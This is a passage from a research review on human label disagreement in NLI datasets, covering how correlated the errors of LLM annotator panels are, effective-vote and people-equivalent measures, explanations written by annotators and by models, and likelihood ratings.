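Two pairs from Jiang and de Marneffe show how a careful reader can choose contradiction when most people don't. In one, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." The question presupposes that something changed, and 20 of 100 people chose contradiction for that or a similar reason, but 76 chose neutral. In the other, the premise is that magnet schools "unfortunately" began the undoing of desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis is that desegregation was ending "thanks to the magnet schools". Of 100 people, 81 chose entailment. But "thanks to", taken literally, expresses approval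 and clashes with "unfortunately", and 13 people chose contradiction. A model that gives more weight to such details than a worker who has 13 seconds would make errors of this kind.

### What nine votes are worth

To put a number on the overlap, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. It works as follows:

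1. For each model, write 1 for every pair it got wrong and 0 for every pair it got right.
2. Compute the correlation between the lists of each two models. Nine models make 36 such comparisons.
3. Take the average, $\bar\phi$.
4. Find how many independent models would give an average error rate as steady, from pair to pair, as the panel's.

For step 4, suppose that every list has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ independent lists has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The average of $k$ correlated lists has variance

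$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391 on the MNLI pairs, so their votes were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. That number would be nine with no correlation and one with perfect correlation.

If two models are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 pairs, an error correlation of 0.391 means that both are wrong on about 172 pairs, compared with about 90 if their errors were independent.

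Adding more models of the same kind helps very little. Five of the nine models were worth 1.96 votes on average, and as $k$ grows the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, here 2.56. The 32 newer models were worth 1.97 votes on the MNLI pairs, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49 and is fewer votes than Kohli's nine were worth.

Models from different companies were nearly as alike as models from the same one. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different companies, 0.437 between OpenAI's two models and 0.435 between Meta's two. The three most similar pairs of models each came from two different companies, and the most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes. Li and colleagues likewise found almost no difference on the MNLI pairs between random panels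 of nine models and panels with no two models from the same company.

The models' similarity explains only part of the drop from nine votes to two. Kohli also simulated ten people per pair by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected, and these ten were worth 5.79 votes on the MNLI pairs. By the same formula, nine people would be worth about 5.5. Simulated people cannot copy one another, but their "errors" still coincide, because hardly anyone misses the majority label when 95 of 100 agree and many people do when 45 of 100 agree. The pairs themselves therefore account for the drop from nine votes to about 5.5, and the models account for the further drop to 2.2.

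The models' shared errors don't seem to come only from pairs that divide people, where the models might share one defensible reading. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 of 100 people agreed, Kohli found that the nine models were worth 2.67 independent votes, slightly more than on the whole sample but far fewer than nine.

Kohli's other measure of the loss is less reliable. It compares the panel's accuracy with that of a simulated panel whose models vote independently. Kohli counted how often each model gives each label, separately for each correct label and each of three levels of human disagreement, and then drew random votes at those rates. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of the MNLI pairs and the real one on 72.0%, a gap of 22 points. But ChaosNLI's second panel of 100 people reached only 86%, so some of the gap is accuracy that no panel could be expected to reach. The simulation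 treats the human majority label as a truth that enough independent votes will uncover, which is wrong for a pair on which people split 48 to 40.

The panel's vote was still more often right when all nine models agreed. They gave the same label on 319 pairs, and it matched the majority label on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 pairs, the vote matched the majority label 63.1% of the time.

### Reordering the labels and reasoning first

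Kohli repeated the MNLI test with four changes to the set-up:

| | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Different wording | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Label names in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Some randomness (temperature 0.5) | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

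The models' shared errors could still come from a preference for a position in the list, although Kohli takes the reversed order as proof that they don't. The original prompt names contradiction last, so if all nine models favoured the last-named label, reversing the list would move their shared errors from contradiction to entailment and could leave the correlation just as high. Settling the question would require checking whether the excess of contradictions survived the reversal, which can't be determined from the totals in the table.

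Li and colleagues reordered the label names for about 490 pairs from each dataset and compared 31 models' individual answers with the answers they gave with the original order. The models changed 1,524 answers on the MNLI pairs and 1,127 on the SNLI pairs, at most about 10% and 7% of the total for each dataset.

When reordering changed a model's answer on an MNLI pair, the new answer was far from random. In 701 cases the model had first given the majority label, and 90.3% of the time it switched to the label that came second among the people. In the other 823 cases the first answer was wrong, and 84.9% of the time the model switched to the majority label. Chance would give about 50% in both cases, since there were two other labels to switch to. Reordering thus mostly moves a model from one reading that people hold to another. Accuracy barely changed, because about 699 answers became right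 and 701 became wrong.

Reordering the prompt therefore can't be used to produce independent votes. Li and colleagues replaced one model's answers at a time with its answers to the reordered prompt and measured how much its errors still resembled the other models'. In 86 of 91 comparisons, including those on αNLI, the resemblance was greater than if the same share of answers had changed at random. They add that some answers might have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated, and that their records can't separate those changes from the effect of reordering.

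Reasoning was the only change that mattered, and it made the models' errors more alike. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the text of the reasoning decides the top answer. If models tend to write similar arguments about a pair, they will choose the same label. The lower accuracy also fits their results, since reasoning made five of their seven models less accurate on the MNLI pairs.

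### The panel against its best member

People use panels because they expect a vote to be more accurate than any single model, but the two studies differ on whether it is. On the SNLI pairs, Kohli's panel was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time. Li and colleagues' panel of 32 scored 86.5%, ahead of its best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 85.3%. The results were reversed on the MNLI pairs, though less clearly. Kohli's panel led its best member by 0.2 points, and Li and colleagues' panel trailed its best member by 3.4.

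The panels' results on SNLI probably differ because the panels contain different models. A majority vote works well when the voters are about equally good. The average accuracy of the 32 models was only four points below that of the best one, so few of them made the vote less accurate. In Kohli's panel, weaker models must often have outvoted Claude. The lead of the panel of 32 is also small, about 12 pairs in 1,000.

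Kohli tried to improve the panel's accuracy by counting its votes differently. Giving more weight to the more accurate models left accuracy on the SNLI pairs at 77.7% and raised it from 72.0% to 72.2% on the MNLI pairs. A standard method that estimates each voter's reliability from the votes alone did slightly worse than plain voting on both sets. Removing a model often helped more. Six of the nine removals raised the panel's accuracy on the MNLI pairs, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

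Similar results appear outside NLI. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Models that were wrong on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three beat the best single model by 0.06 points. Identifying the best single model requires enough labelled items to compare the models, though.

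### How many people a panel is worth

Effective votes depend on a single correct label, which is a poor standard for pairs that divide people. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent across the three labels, a model that gives the 30 percent label counts as just as wrong as one that gives the 10 percent label. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how close the panel's vote shares were to people's.

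They express the answer as a number of people. Let $h$ be the shares of the 100 people for a pair and $q$ the shares of the models' votes. The squared error is $\sum_c(q(c)-h(c))^2$. A single person drawn at random from the crowd puts the whole vote on one label, and the expected squared error of that vote is $1-\sum_c h(c)^2$, which is also the chance that two people drawn at random give different labels. With $m$ people, the expected error is $m$ times smaller. The panel is therefore worth

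$$\nu=\frac{\text{average over pairs of }\;1-\sum_c h(c)^2}{\text{average over pairs of }\;\sum_c\left(q(c)-h(c)\right)^2}$$

people. On the MNLI pairs this is $0.454/0.197$, or 2.3 people, and on the SNLI pairs it is $0.340/0.091$, or 3.75. Asking three people, in other words, would give a better estimate of the MNLI label shares than asking 32 language models.

The pair about Liddy's campaign, which people labelled 66% entailment, 32% neutral and 2% contradiction, shows what such a number means. For one person drawn at random, the expected squared error is

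$$1-(0.66^2+0.32^2+0.02^2)=0.4616$$

A judge that always gives the majority label has an error of

$$0.34^2+0.32^2+0.02^2=0.2184$$

Dividing the two gives 2.1, so a judge that knows only the majority label is worth 2.1 people on this pair, nearly as many as the 32 models are worth on average.

How many people the majority label is worth depends on the pair. If people split between only two labels and a share $M$ choose the more popular one, that label is worth $M/(1-M)$ people, which is nine for a 90 to 10 split and one for an even split. A judge that always picked neutral for the Liddy pair would be worth half a person. On the same pair, a panel of 32 with 21 votes for entailment and 11 for neutral would match the people's shares so closely that it would be worth about 470 people. A large panel can therefore score highly on this measure. The 32 models score low because they mostly choose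 the same label, and sometimes the wrong one.

One average model is worth about 1.05 people on the MNLI pairs and 1.27 on the SNLI pairs, according to Li and colleagues' formulas. Adding 31 more models roughly doubled the first figure and tripled the second. If further models resembled these, an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4 people on the MNLI pairs and 4.0 on the SNLI pairs.

Some of the panel's error is the same lean towards certain labels on every pair. On the MNLI pairs this lean makes up 11.3% of the squared error, and 10 to 12 of every 100 votes would have to change label for the models' overall totals to match people's. On the SNLI pairs about 5 of every 100 would have to change. The size of the lean is compatible with the guess about strictness, but it doesn't show which labels the models favour. Most of the error varies from pair to pair, so correcting the lean would not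 bring the panel close to people.

Asking one model to predict how people's labels divide may also work better than polling a panel of models. On Kohli's MNLI pairs, about 27 of every 100 panel votes would have to change label to match the people's shares. When Lail asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict how 100 people had divided, the figure was 23. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Lail's average includes the SNLI pairs, which people dispute less.

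A third measure in Li and colleagues' study puts the 32 models higher, at the equivalent of 4.2 people on the MNLI pairs and 6.5 on the SNLI pairs. It counts how many different kinds of error the panel contains and ignores how large the pooled error is. For example, suppose people split evenly between two labels on each of four pairs. One panel has two models that answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and two that answer 1, 2, 1, 2. Another has one model of each kind and, for each, a partner that always gives the opposite answer. The second panel's votes split evenly on every pair, exactly as people's do, while the first panel is unanimous on two of the four. Both panels get the same score because the measure ignores whether errors add up or cancel.

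The pooled error is the relevant measure for anyone who wants to know how people would answer. The variety score is more useful for choosing a panel.

### Swapping strong models for different ones

Li and colleagues compared all 201,376 possible panels of five models and all 3,365,856 panels of seven from the set of 32. For both sizes and on both datasets, at least one panel was more accurate and more varied than the natural choice, a panel of the most accurate models.

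They then tried a simpler method. They started with the top-scoring models, replaced at most two of them, and kept the most varied of the panels whose accuracy went up. The table gives the accuracy of the panel's vote and the number of people the panel is equivalent to by pooled error, before and after the swap.

| Panel | Accuracy, top scorers | Accuracy, after swaps | People, top scorers | People, after swaps |
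|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, five models | 73.25% | 74.05% | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| MNLI, seven models | 72.15% | 72.35% | 2.20 | 2.49 |
| SNLI, five models | 86.85% | 87.10% | 2.49 | 3.26 |
| SNLI, seven models | 85.90% | 87.00% | 2.58 | 3.44 |

The five best models on the MNLI pairs included three versions of Kimi. The recipe replaced one of them and Qwen3.7-plus with GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th. The resulting five were worth more people than all 32 models together. On the SNLI pairs, the recipe replaced the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fourth best with the models ranked 30th and last.

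A panel of five models can improve by replacing its best member with the worst model, because one member's vote matters only when the other four are split. A strong model that shares most of its errors with the other four adds nothing on the pairs they all get wrong. A weaker model with different errors can sometimes cast the correct deciding vote when the others are split.

The gains in accuracy are too small to trust. Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same 1,000 pairs. An improvement of 0.25 points amounts to two or three pairs, and a search through 3,645 candidate five-model panels would probably find a gain that size by luck. In a later check, they replaced six of the 32 models. The new top five on the MNLI pairs already had the highest accuracy of all 201,376 possible panels, so no swap could improve it. The gains in people, between 13% and 33%, are larger and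 appear in all four rows, but they also need to be tested on pairs that were not used to choose the panels.

Some support comes from outside NLI. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models chosen for variety with equally capable panels. The varied panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine, but the differences were small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the varied panels gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the others.

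Even if the method holds up, the particular sets of models are not worth copying, because Li and colleagues recorded the model names they requested but could not independently confirm which version the service behind each name was running.

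## Reasons given by people and by models

Votes show that annotators disagree but not why. Jiang and de Marneffe had to infer the causes of disagreement in ChaosNLI from the sentences and the votes, and a panel's effective votes don't show why its models make the same mistakes. The direct way to find out is to ask for a reason along with each label. Researchers first asked people for reasons, then showed people's reasons to models, and later had models write their own.

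### Two reasons for one label

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 MNLI pairs. Each pair has at least ten explained labels, from a pool of 48 English speakers. These annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves, whereas workers on an older dataset, e-SNLI, had to justify a label that somebody else had already fixed as correct, whether or not they agreed with it.

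The original annotators had disagreed on most of the LiveNLI pairs but agreed on 12. The new annotators disagreed on some of those 12 as well, and gave legitimate reasons for their labels.

In one pair, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Contradiction got 65% of the labels and neutral 35%. One person chose contradiction because the speaker complains about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain of the summer heat. The first two chose the same label for different reasons. The first took the sentences as conflicting descriptions of the same season, while the second guessed at the speaker's tastes. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases of this kind, in about 13% of the pairs.

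The explanations also showed that annotators sometimes judged different parts of the same hypothesis, a cause of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe had missed. This happened in 28 of the 122 pairs, making it the third most common cause. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. Some annotators judged whether the following was large. Others took that for granted and judged whether air strikes were the reason for it. One of the latter chose contradiction, arguing that a single issue wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight.

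One of the researchers sorted the pairs by cause again, using the explanations, and the result agreed poorly with the earlier sorting (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the difference may arise because the sorting is a matter of judgement, but the low agreement suggests that linguists who see only the sentences and votes are not very good at guessing what annotators had in mind.

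### Taking a reason back

An explanation can also expose a mistake. In LiveNLI, six responses showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for mistakes systematically. Four annotators with training in linguistics labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs and wrote a sentence to explain each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation for a pair, including their own, made sense for its label. The explanations were shown without names.

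In the pair shown in the table, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Explanation | Author's later verdict | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper. | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise mentions only how low the price may be. | Yes | 3 of 3 |
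| Neutral | The maximum cost of newspaper preprints is not given in the context. | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. | No | 2 of 3 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who explained it still stand by their explanations. Entailment and contradiction are therefore errors here, and neutral is not. A rule based on the other annotators' verdicts would have kept contradiction, because two of those three annotators accepted the explanation for it. The annotator who explained it was probably right to withdraw the explanation, since the lowest price does not determine the highest.

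When annotators checked their own labels, they judged 129 of the 878 to be errors, about one in seven. The average pair had 1.76 labels before the check and 1.50 after it, so much of the disagreement remained. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on one measure, or to 0.69 when the other annotators' verdicts decided which labels to keep. Part of that rise is automatic, because the procedure deletes labels that people reject.

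An annotator may have withdrawn a reason because they found someone else's more persuasive, so a withdrawn reason is not always a mistake. The annotators also differed in strictness. In another premise, Tommy brings a picture down "on his head", where "his" could refer to Tommy or another man. One annotator accepted all five explanations for that pair, which covered all three labels, and another rejected all five, including their own.

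Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether a model could find the errors. They had GPT-4 score how much sense each explanation made and ranked the 878 labels by average score. Of the 100 labels it rated worst, 46 were errors. The worst 100 included 47 errors when the labels were ranked by the other annotators' verdicts, and 35 when they were ranked by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 people had chosen them. A random 100 would include about 15. Over the whole ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the other annotators (an average precision of 31.3 against 46.5). It also gave the withdrawn contradiction in the table a score of 0.9, as high as any explanation for that pair.

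### One reason for two labels

People can also give nearly the same reason and still choose different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the premise is that a woman is preparing dinner and the hypothesis is that she is making dessert. Two annotators both noted that the premise doesn't mention dessert. One chose neutral because the premise doesn't rule dessert out either, and the other chose contradiction because dessert is a different kind of food.

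Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into eight kinds of reason, such as a conflict in logic, world knowledge, or something the premise doesn't mention. They then measured how similar four annotators' explanations were for each way the four had split over the label. The similarity score compares the meaning of the texts, and a higher score means they are more alike.

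| Split of the four labels | Same kind of reason, VariErr | Text similarity, VariErr | Same kind of reason, LiveNLI | Text similarity, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.76 | 52.9 | 0.62 | 58.1 |
| 3–1 | 0.60 | 52.8 | 0.56 | 54.5 |
| 2–2 | 0.56 | 49.2 | 0.60 | 55.3 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.50 | 48.2 | 0.54 | 53.6 |

In VariErr, the explanations were as similar when one person chose a different label as when everyone agreed. Hong and colleagues conclude that disagreement over labels can hide agreement about what the sentences mean. The dessert pair supports this, but the similarity scores are weaker evidence. Any two explanations of the same pair mention the same things, such as the dinner and the dessert, so they will look alike even if the people who wrote them understood the pair differently.

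Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, show how much a pair's subject matter dominates the explanations people write for it. They trained a classifier to tell which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation. Even after they subtracted the part of each text's numerical representation that matched the pair, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Each annotator evidently has consistent habits that are hard to detect in a single explanation.

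Hong and colleagues describe some annotators' habits. In LiveNLI, one person relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of their explanations and another in 16%. In VariErr, one annotator chose neutral for 44% of their labels and another for nearly 60%. All four VariErr annotators chose neutral more than any other label, so the dataset's labels partly reflect their leanings. Prompting two small models to imitate one of these annotators worked poorly, even with 50 examples of the person's answers. Training the models on that person's answers worked better.

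### Showing the reasons to a model

A few explained labels might be able to replace one hundred bare ones. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, their 2024 study of first-token probabilities. They used Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take the 341 VariErr pairs that have exactly four explanations.
2. Ask the model to choose a label by letter, with the four explanations listed as comments between the pair and the options.
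3. In a second version, end each comment with "so I choose" and the annotator's label.
4. Either show all four comments at once, or show one at a time and average the four results.
5. Repeat with the labels in all six orders, and with the comments in every order when the model sees them together. Average again.
6. Turn the scores for the three letters into shares and compare them with the shares of the 100 people in ChaosNLI.

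They added the label in step 3 because the models sometimes treated a comment supporting neutral, such as one that said the premise did "not mention" something, as support for contradiction. One annotator likewise treated missing information about the dessert as a contradiction.

The second part of the study tested whether the shares were good enough to train on. Chen and colleagues took RoBERTa classifiers already trained on MNLI, trained them further on the 341 pairs with each set of shares as the target, and tested them on other ChaosNLI pairs. The table gives results for comments shown one at a time, with shares from the exponential formula at a temperature of 20. The F1 score is within a point of accuracy in every row except the row for Llama 3 alone, where accuracy was 0.595.

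| Source of the shares | Total variation distance | Distance correlation | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people (ChaosNLI) | 0 | 1 | 0.650 |
| Five original MNLI labels | 0.295 | 0.795 | 0.604 |
| Four VariErr labels | 0.296 | 0.688 | 0.589 |
| Mixtral alone | 0.342 | 0.593 | 0.472 |
| Mixtral with explanations | 0.290 | 0.713 | 0.505 |
| Mixtral with explanations and labels | 0.232 | 0.709 | 0.576 |
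| Llama 3 alone | 0.260 | 0.677 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3 with explanations | 0.260 | 0.812 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3 with explanations and labels | 0.254 | 0.802 | 0.621 |

For Mixtral alone, 34 of every 100 votes would have to change label to match people's shares. With explanations and labels, 23 would. Llama 3's shares were closer to people's at the start, and adding explanations and labels hardly changed the distance. Yet the F1 of the classifier trained on Llama 3's shares rose by almost nine points with explanations and labels, while its accuracy rose by only about two. Mixtral's best shares were closer to people's than Llama 3's, but the classifier trained on them was worse.

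Chen and colleagues conclude that a distance averaged over single pairs is incomplete as a measure, so they add distance correlation, which measures whether pairs with similar human shares also have similar model shares. Blending every answer with an even split shrinks all the distances between pairs by the same factor and leaves this score unchanged, so a model can't raise it just by giving less confident answers. They do not discuss this useful property.

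The published KL figures for the trained classifiers are a third of their usual size, probably because the software averaged over the three labels. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the human labels, so the gap between two classifiers should be the same on both measures, but in the published figures it is three times as large on cross-entropy. Multiplied by three, the KL divergence is 0.201 after training on 100 people's shares, 0.255 with Llama 3's best version and 0.375 with Mixtral alone. By the same arithmetic, a guess of one third for each label would score about 0.36 on these test pairs, so the classifier trained on Mixtral's unaided shares did no better than that guess.

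The gain for training is modest even with Llama 3. The five labels that came with MNLI give an F1 of 0.604, compared with 0.621 for Llama 3 with explanations and labels. On a test set of about 629 pairs, the difference is roughly 11 pairs.

### Reasons written by models

If a model can write the explanations, people need only supply labels, but early results were discouraging. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3 list every label that a good share of people would choose for a pair and explain each one. It named exactly the right labels for 25% of pairs without explaining, and for 20% when it explained first. About 80% of the explanations they checked supported their label, and only about 60% were also plausible. Explanations for contradiction were the worst. In one pair, the premise is that a church followed a temple to Jupiter on the same site, and the hypothesis is that the church had such a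 temple. GPT-3's explanation for contradiction ended with the statement that this "may or may not have been true", which is a reason for neutral.

In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the same 341 pairs with explanations by Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote as many reasons as it could for every label. The researchers then selected either one reason for each of the three labels, which required no human labels, or as many reasons for each label as there were people who had chosen it. For example, if three people had chosen entailment and one had chosen neutral, they took three reasons for entailment and one for neutral.

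Llama 3's figures differ from those in the last table mainly because these shares come from dividing each raw score by the total.

| Explanations shown | Total variation distance | Distance correlation | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3, by people | 0.269 | 0.771 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3, its own, one per label | 0.310 | 0.744 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3, its own, matched to VariErr labels | 0.266 | 0.760 | 0.626 |
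| Llama 3, its own, matched to MNLI labels | 0.275 | 0.849 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o, none | 0.289 | 0.703 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4o, by people | 0.223 | 0.769 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o, its own, one per label | 0.275 | 0.752 | 0.561 |
| GPT-4o, its own, matched to VariErr labels | 0.226 | 0.761 | 0.598 |

The models' reasons worked about as well as people's when human labels guided the choice of reasons. Without human labels they helped much less, and Llama 3's shares moved further from people's, though the results in the other two columns still improved. Llama 3 did best with reasons matched to the five MNLI labels, with an F1 close to the 0.653 from training on the full 100-person shares in this study.

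### Are the reasons more than votes?

An explanation supports a particular label, so a model given four explanations can also infer four labels. From "Krugman is a columnist, he doesn't write novels", a model can infer which label the writer chose even if the prompt leaves it out. A model that only counted these labels would come closer to the 100 people's judgments without learning anything from the reasons.

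That explanation is for a pair that Chen and colleagues worked through in 2024. The premise is that Krugman's column will be called The Dismal Science, and the hypothesis is "Krugman writes novels." In their comments, two annotators argue for contradiction and two for neutral. The researchers gave the comments to Mixtral one after another, using a prompt variant that presents them as the model's own earlier reply.

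| Comments seen | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| One for contradiction | 7% | 32% | 61% |
| Both for contradiction | 7% | 31% | 62% |
| Both, and one for neutral | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| All four | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| All four, in reverse order | 14% | 45% | 41% |

Without comments, Mixtral chose contradiction and gave as its reason that the text "does not give any information about Krugman writing novels", which is again a reason for neutral. The first comment supported contradiction, yet contradiction lost 17 points and neutral nearly tripled. Some of the effect therefore comes from the presence of comments, not their content.

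The final shares are also easy to reproduce without a model. The four votes divide 0%, 50% and 50%. A weighted average of 60% those shares and 40% an even three-way split gives 13%, 43% and 43%. This result is closer to the bottom row than the row above it is, although both rows come from the same four comments.

Over all 341 pairs, distance correlation can distinguish between the two accounts, since blending votes with an even split doesn't change it. The four VariErr labels score 0.688 by themselves. Mixtral with explanations scores about 0.71, so it may be doing little more than softening the votes. Llama 3 scores 0.677 alone and about 0.81 with explanations, which is better than the votes or the model separately, so it must be combining the votes with its own reading of the pair. It may not need the written reasons for that, since averaging the four votes with the label shares it gives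 without explanations might do as well.

In the follow-up study's one test of the reasons themselves, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced people's explanations with ones that supported the same label but came from a different pair. The results got much worse, and the shares drifted towards an even split, so the models were not just counting labels. But an explanation of a different pair is distracting as well as uninformative, so this doesn't show that good reasons help. A cleaner test would give the model the four labels without any reasons.

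The quality of the reasons seems to matter little. One person checked 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations, and the rejected ones worked slightly better than the approved ones. The differences were tiny and rest on one person's judgment, but they give no sign that a convincing reason helps the model estimate how many people would share it. On the first round of ANLI, a classifier trained on the label shares Llama 3 produced with human explanations had an F1 of 0.400, and one trained on the four labels alone had 0.402.

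VariErr's annotators each took about 26 hours to label and explain 500 pairs, or three minutes a pair, so four explained labels take roughly 12 minutes of skilled work. At ChaosNLI's median of 13 seconds per MNLI label, 100 labels take about 22 minutes. If a model can write the reasons, people only have to supply the labels, which saves most of those 12 minutes.

### Models that check their own reasons

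In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced all the people in the VariErr procedure with language models. Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote explanations for the 500 pairs and then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

In the first step, the prompt allowed the models to decline to justify an indefensible label, but three of the four wrote reasons for all three labels on every pair. The fourth defended an average of 2.87 labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for people. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 8,845 explanations, more than four times as many as the annotators.

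Filtering out labels whose explanations scored low partly fixed this. For most models, raising the score threshold to about 0.8 brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI shares, but higher thresholds also removed good labels. The models also gave lower scores when they saw competing explanations together. Llama 3.1 8B gave its explanations an average score of 0.80 when it saw them one at a time and 0.50 when it saw them together.

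Zuo and colleagues report that removing the errors found by models improved a classifier's training more than removing those found by people. But the errors found by people, in VariErr, are labels that someone chose and then took back. Many of the errors found by models, in EVADE, must be labels that nobody would have chosen, and the model gave reasons for them only because the prompt asked it to. EVADE is therefore better evidence that models can find their own errors than that they can find annotators' errors, which GPT-4's ranking tested more directly.

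### Model outputs as participants

In all these experiments, the models either started from human labels or had to argue for labels chosen in advance. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, treated models more like annotators. They gave the models the exact instructions the human annotators had received, with no solved examples, and counted each output as one participant. Using those instructions avoids a weakness of the panels of nine and 32 models, whose prompt named the labels without defining them.

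Kulmizev and colleagues looked for variety across generation settings for one model, across model sizes within a family, and across different models pooled together. Ensembles could produce label distributions similar to people's, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgements, and they disagreed with each other in a different pattern than people do. A pool's label totals can therefore be about right even when its members disagree about different things than people would. The researchers conclude that models can help to generate varied annotations but can't simply replace human annotators where the diversity of human judgement matters.

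The models also wrote longer explanations than people did, with much less variety of style. All four models in Zuo and colleagues' study also reused the same sentence patterns more often than people did, even though the prompt told them not to repeat themselves. Three of the four did reuse fewer three-word phrases from one explanation to the next than people did.

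## Likelihood judged on a scale from 0 to 100

A written reason for a label seldom shows how likely the person thought the hypothesis was, and the three labels don't record this either. Under MNLI's wording, "John won the raffle" and "John lost the raffle" are both neutral, although John's chance of winning is one in a million. Some researchers therefore ask people and models for a likelihood instead of a label.

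### What "neutral" covers

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate 61,597 SNLI pairs with a slider that ran from impossible to certain. One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." SNLI gives all five of these hypotheses the label neutral:

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
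| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

Likelihoods also vary somewhat within the other two labels. Given a boy who hits a ball with a bat, SNLI labels the hypothesis that he is playing in a baseball game as entailment, but it was rated 78% likely. Given a wrestler who is celebrating while his opponent cries, SNLI labels the hypothesis that he is undefeated as a contradiction, but it was rated 50% likely.

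Labels lose information that is useful for training. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on 55,517 of the rated pairs, its predictions for new pairs correlated with people's ratings at 0.63. When they instead trained it on roughly 500,000 other SNLI pairs, replacing each label with the average rating for that label (93% for entailment, 43% for neutral and 2% for contradiction), the correlation was only 0.50.

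Each rating in this dataset is the average of only two or three people's answers, too few to show whether people agreed on a middling likelihood or some answered high and others low.

### The ProbCOPA pairs

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 pairs of a premise and a possible effect. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, is built from COPA, a 2011 set of 1,000 short puzzles in which the reader picks the likelier of two causes or effects. They split 105 of the puzzles about effects into two pairs each. For example, the premise "A drought occurred in the region" is paired once with "The crops perished" and once with "The water became contaminated".

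They illustrate this kind of inference with an accident on a highway. "Traffic was worse than usual" is likely but not guaranteed, since drivers may have heard the news and stayed away. "Traffic was largely unaffected" is unlikely, but someone may have moved the cars quickly. As with the raffle, the labels for these two hypotheses would depend on how the instructions define entailment and contradiction.

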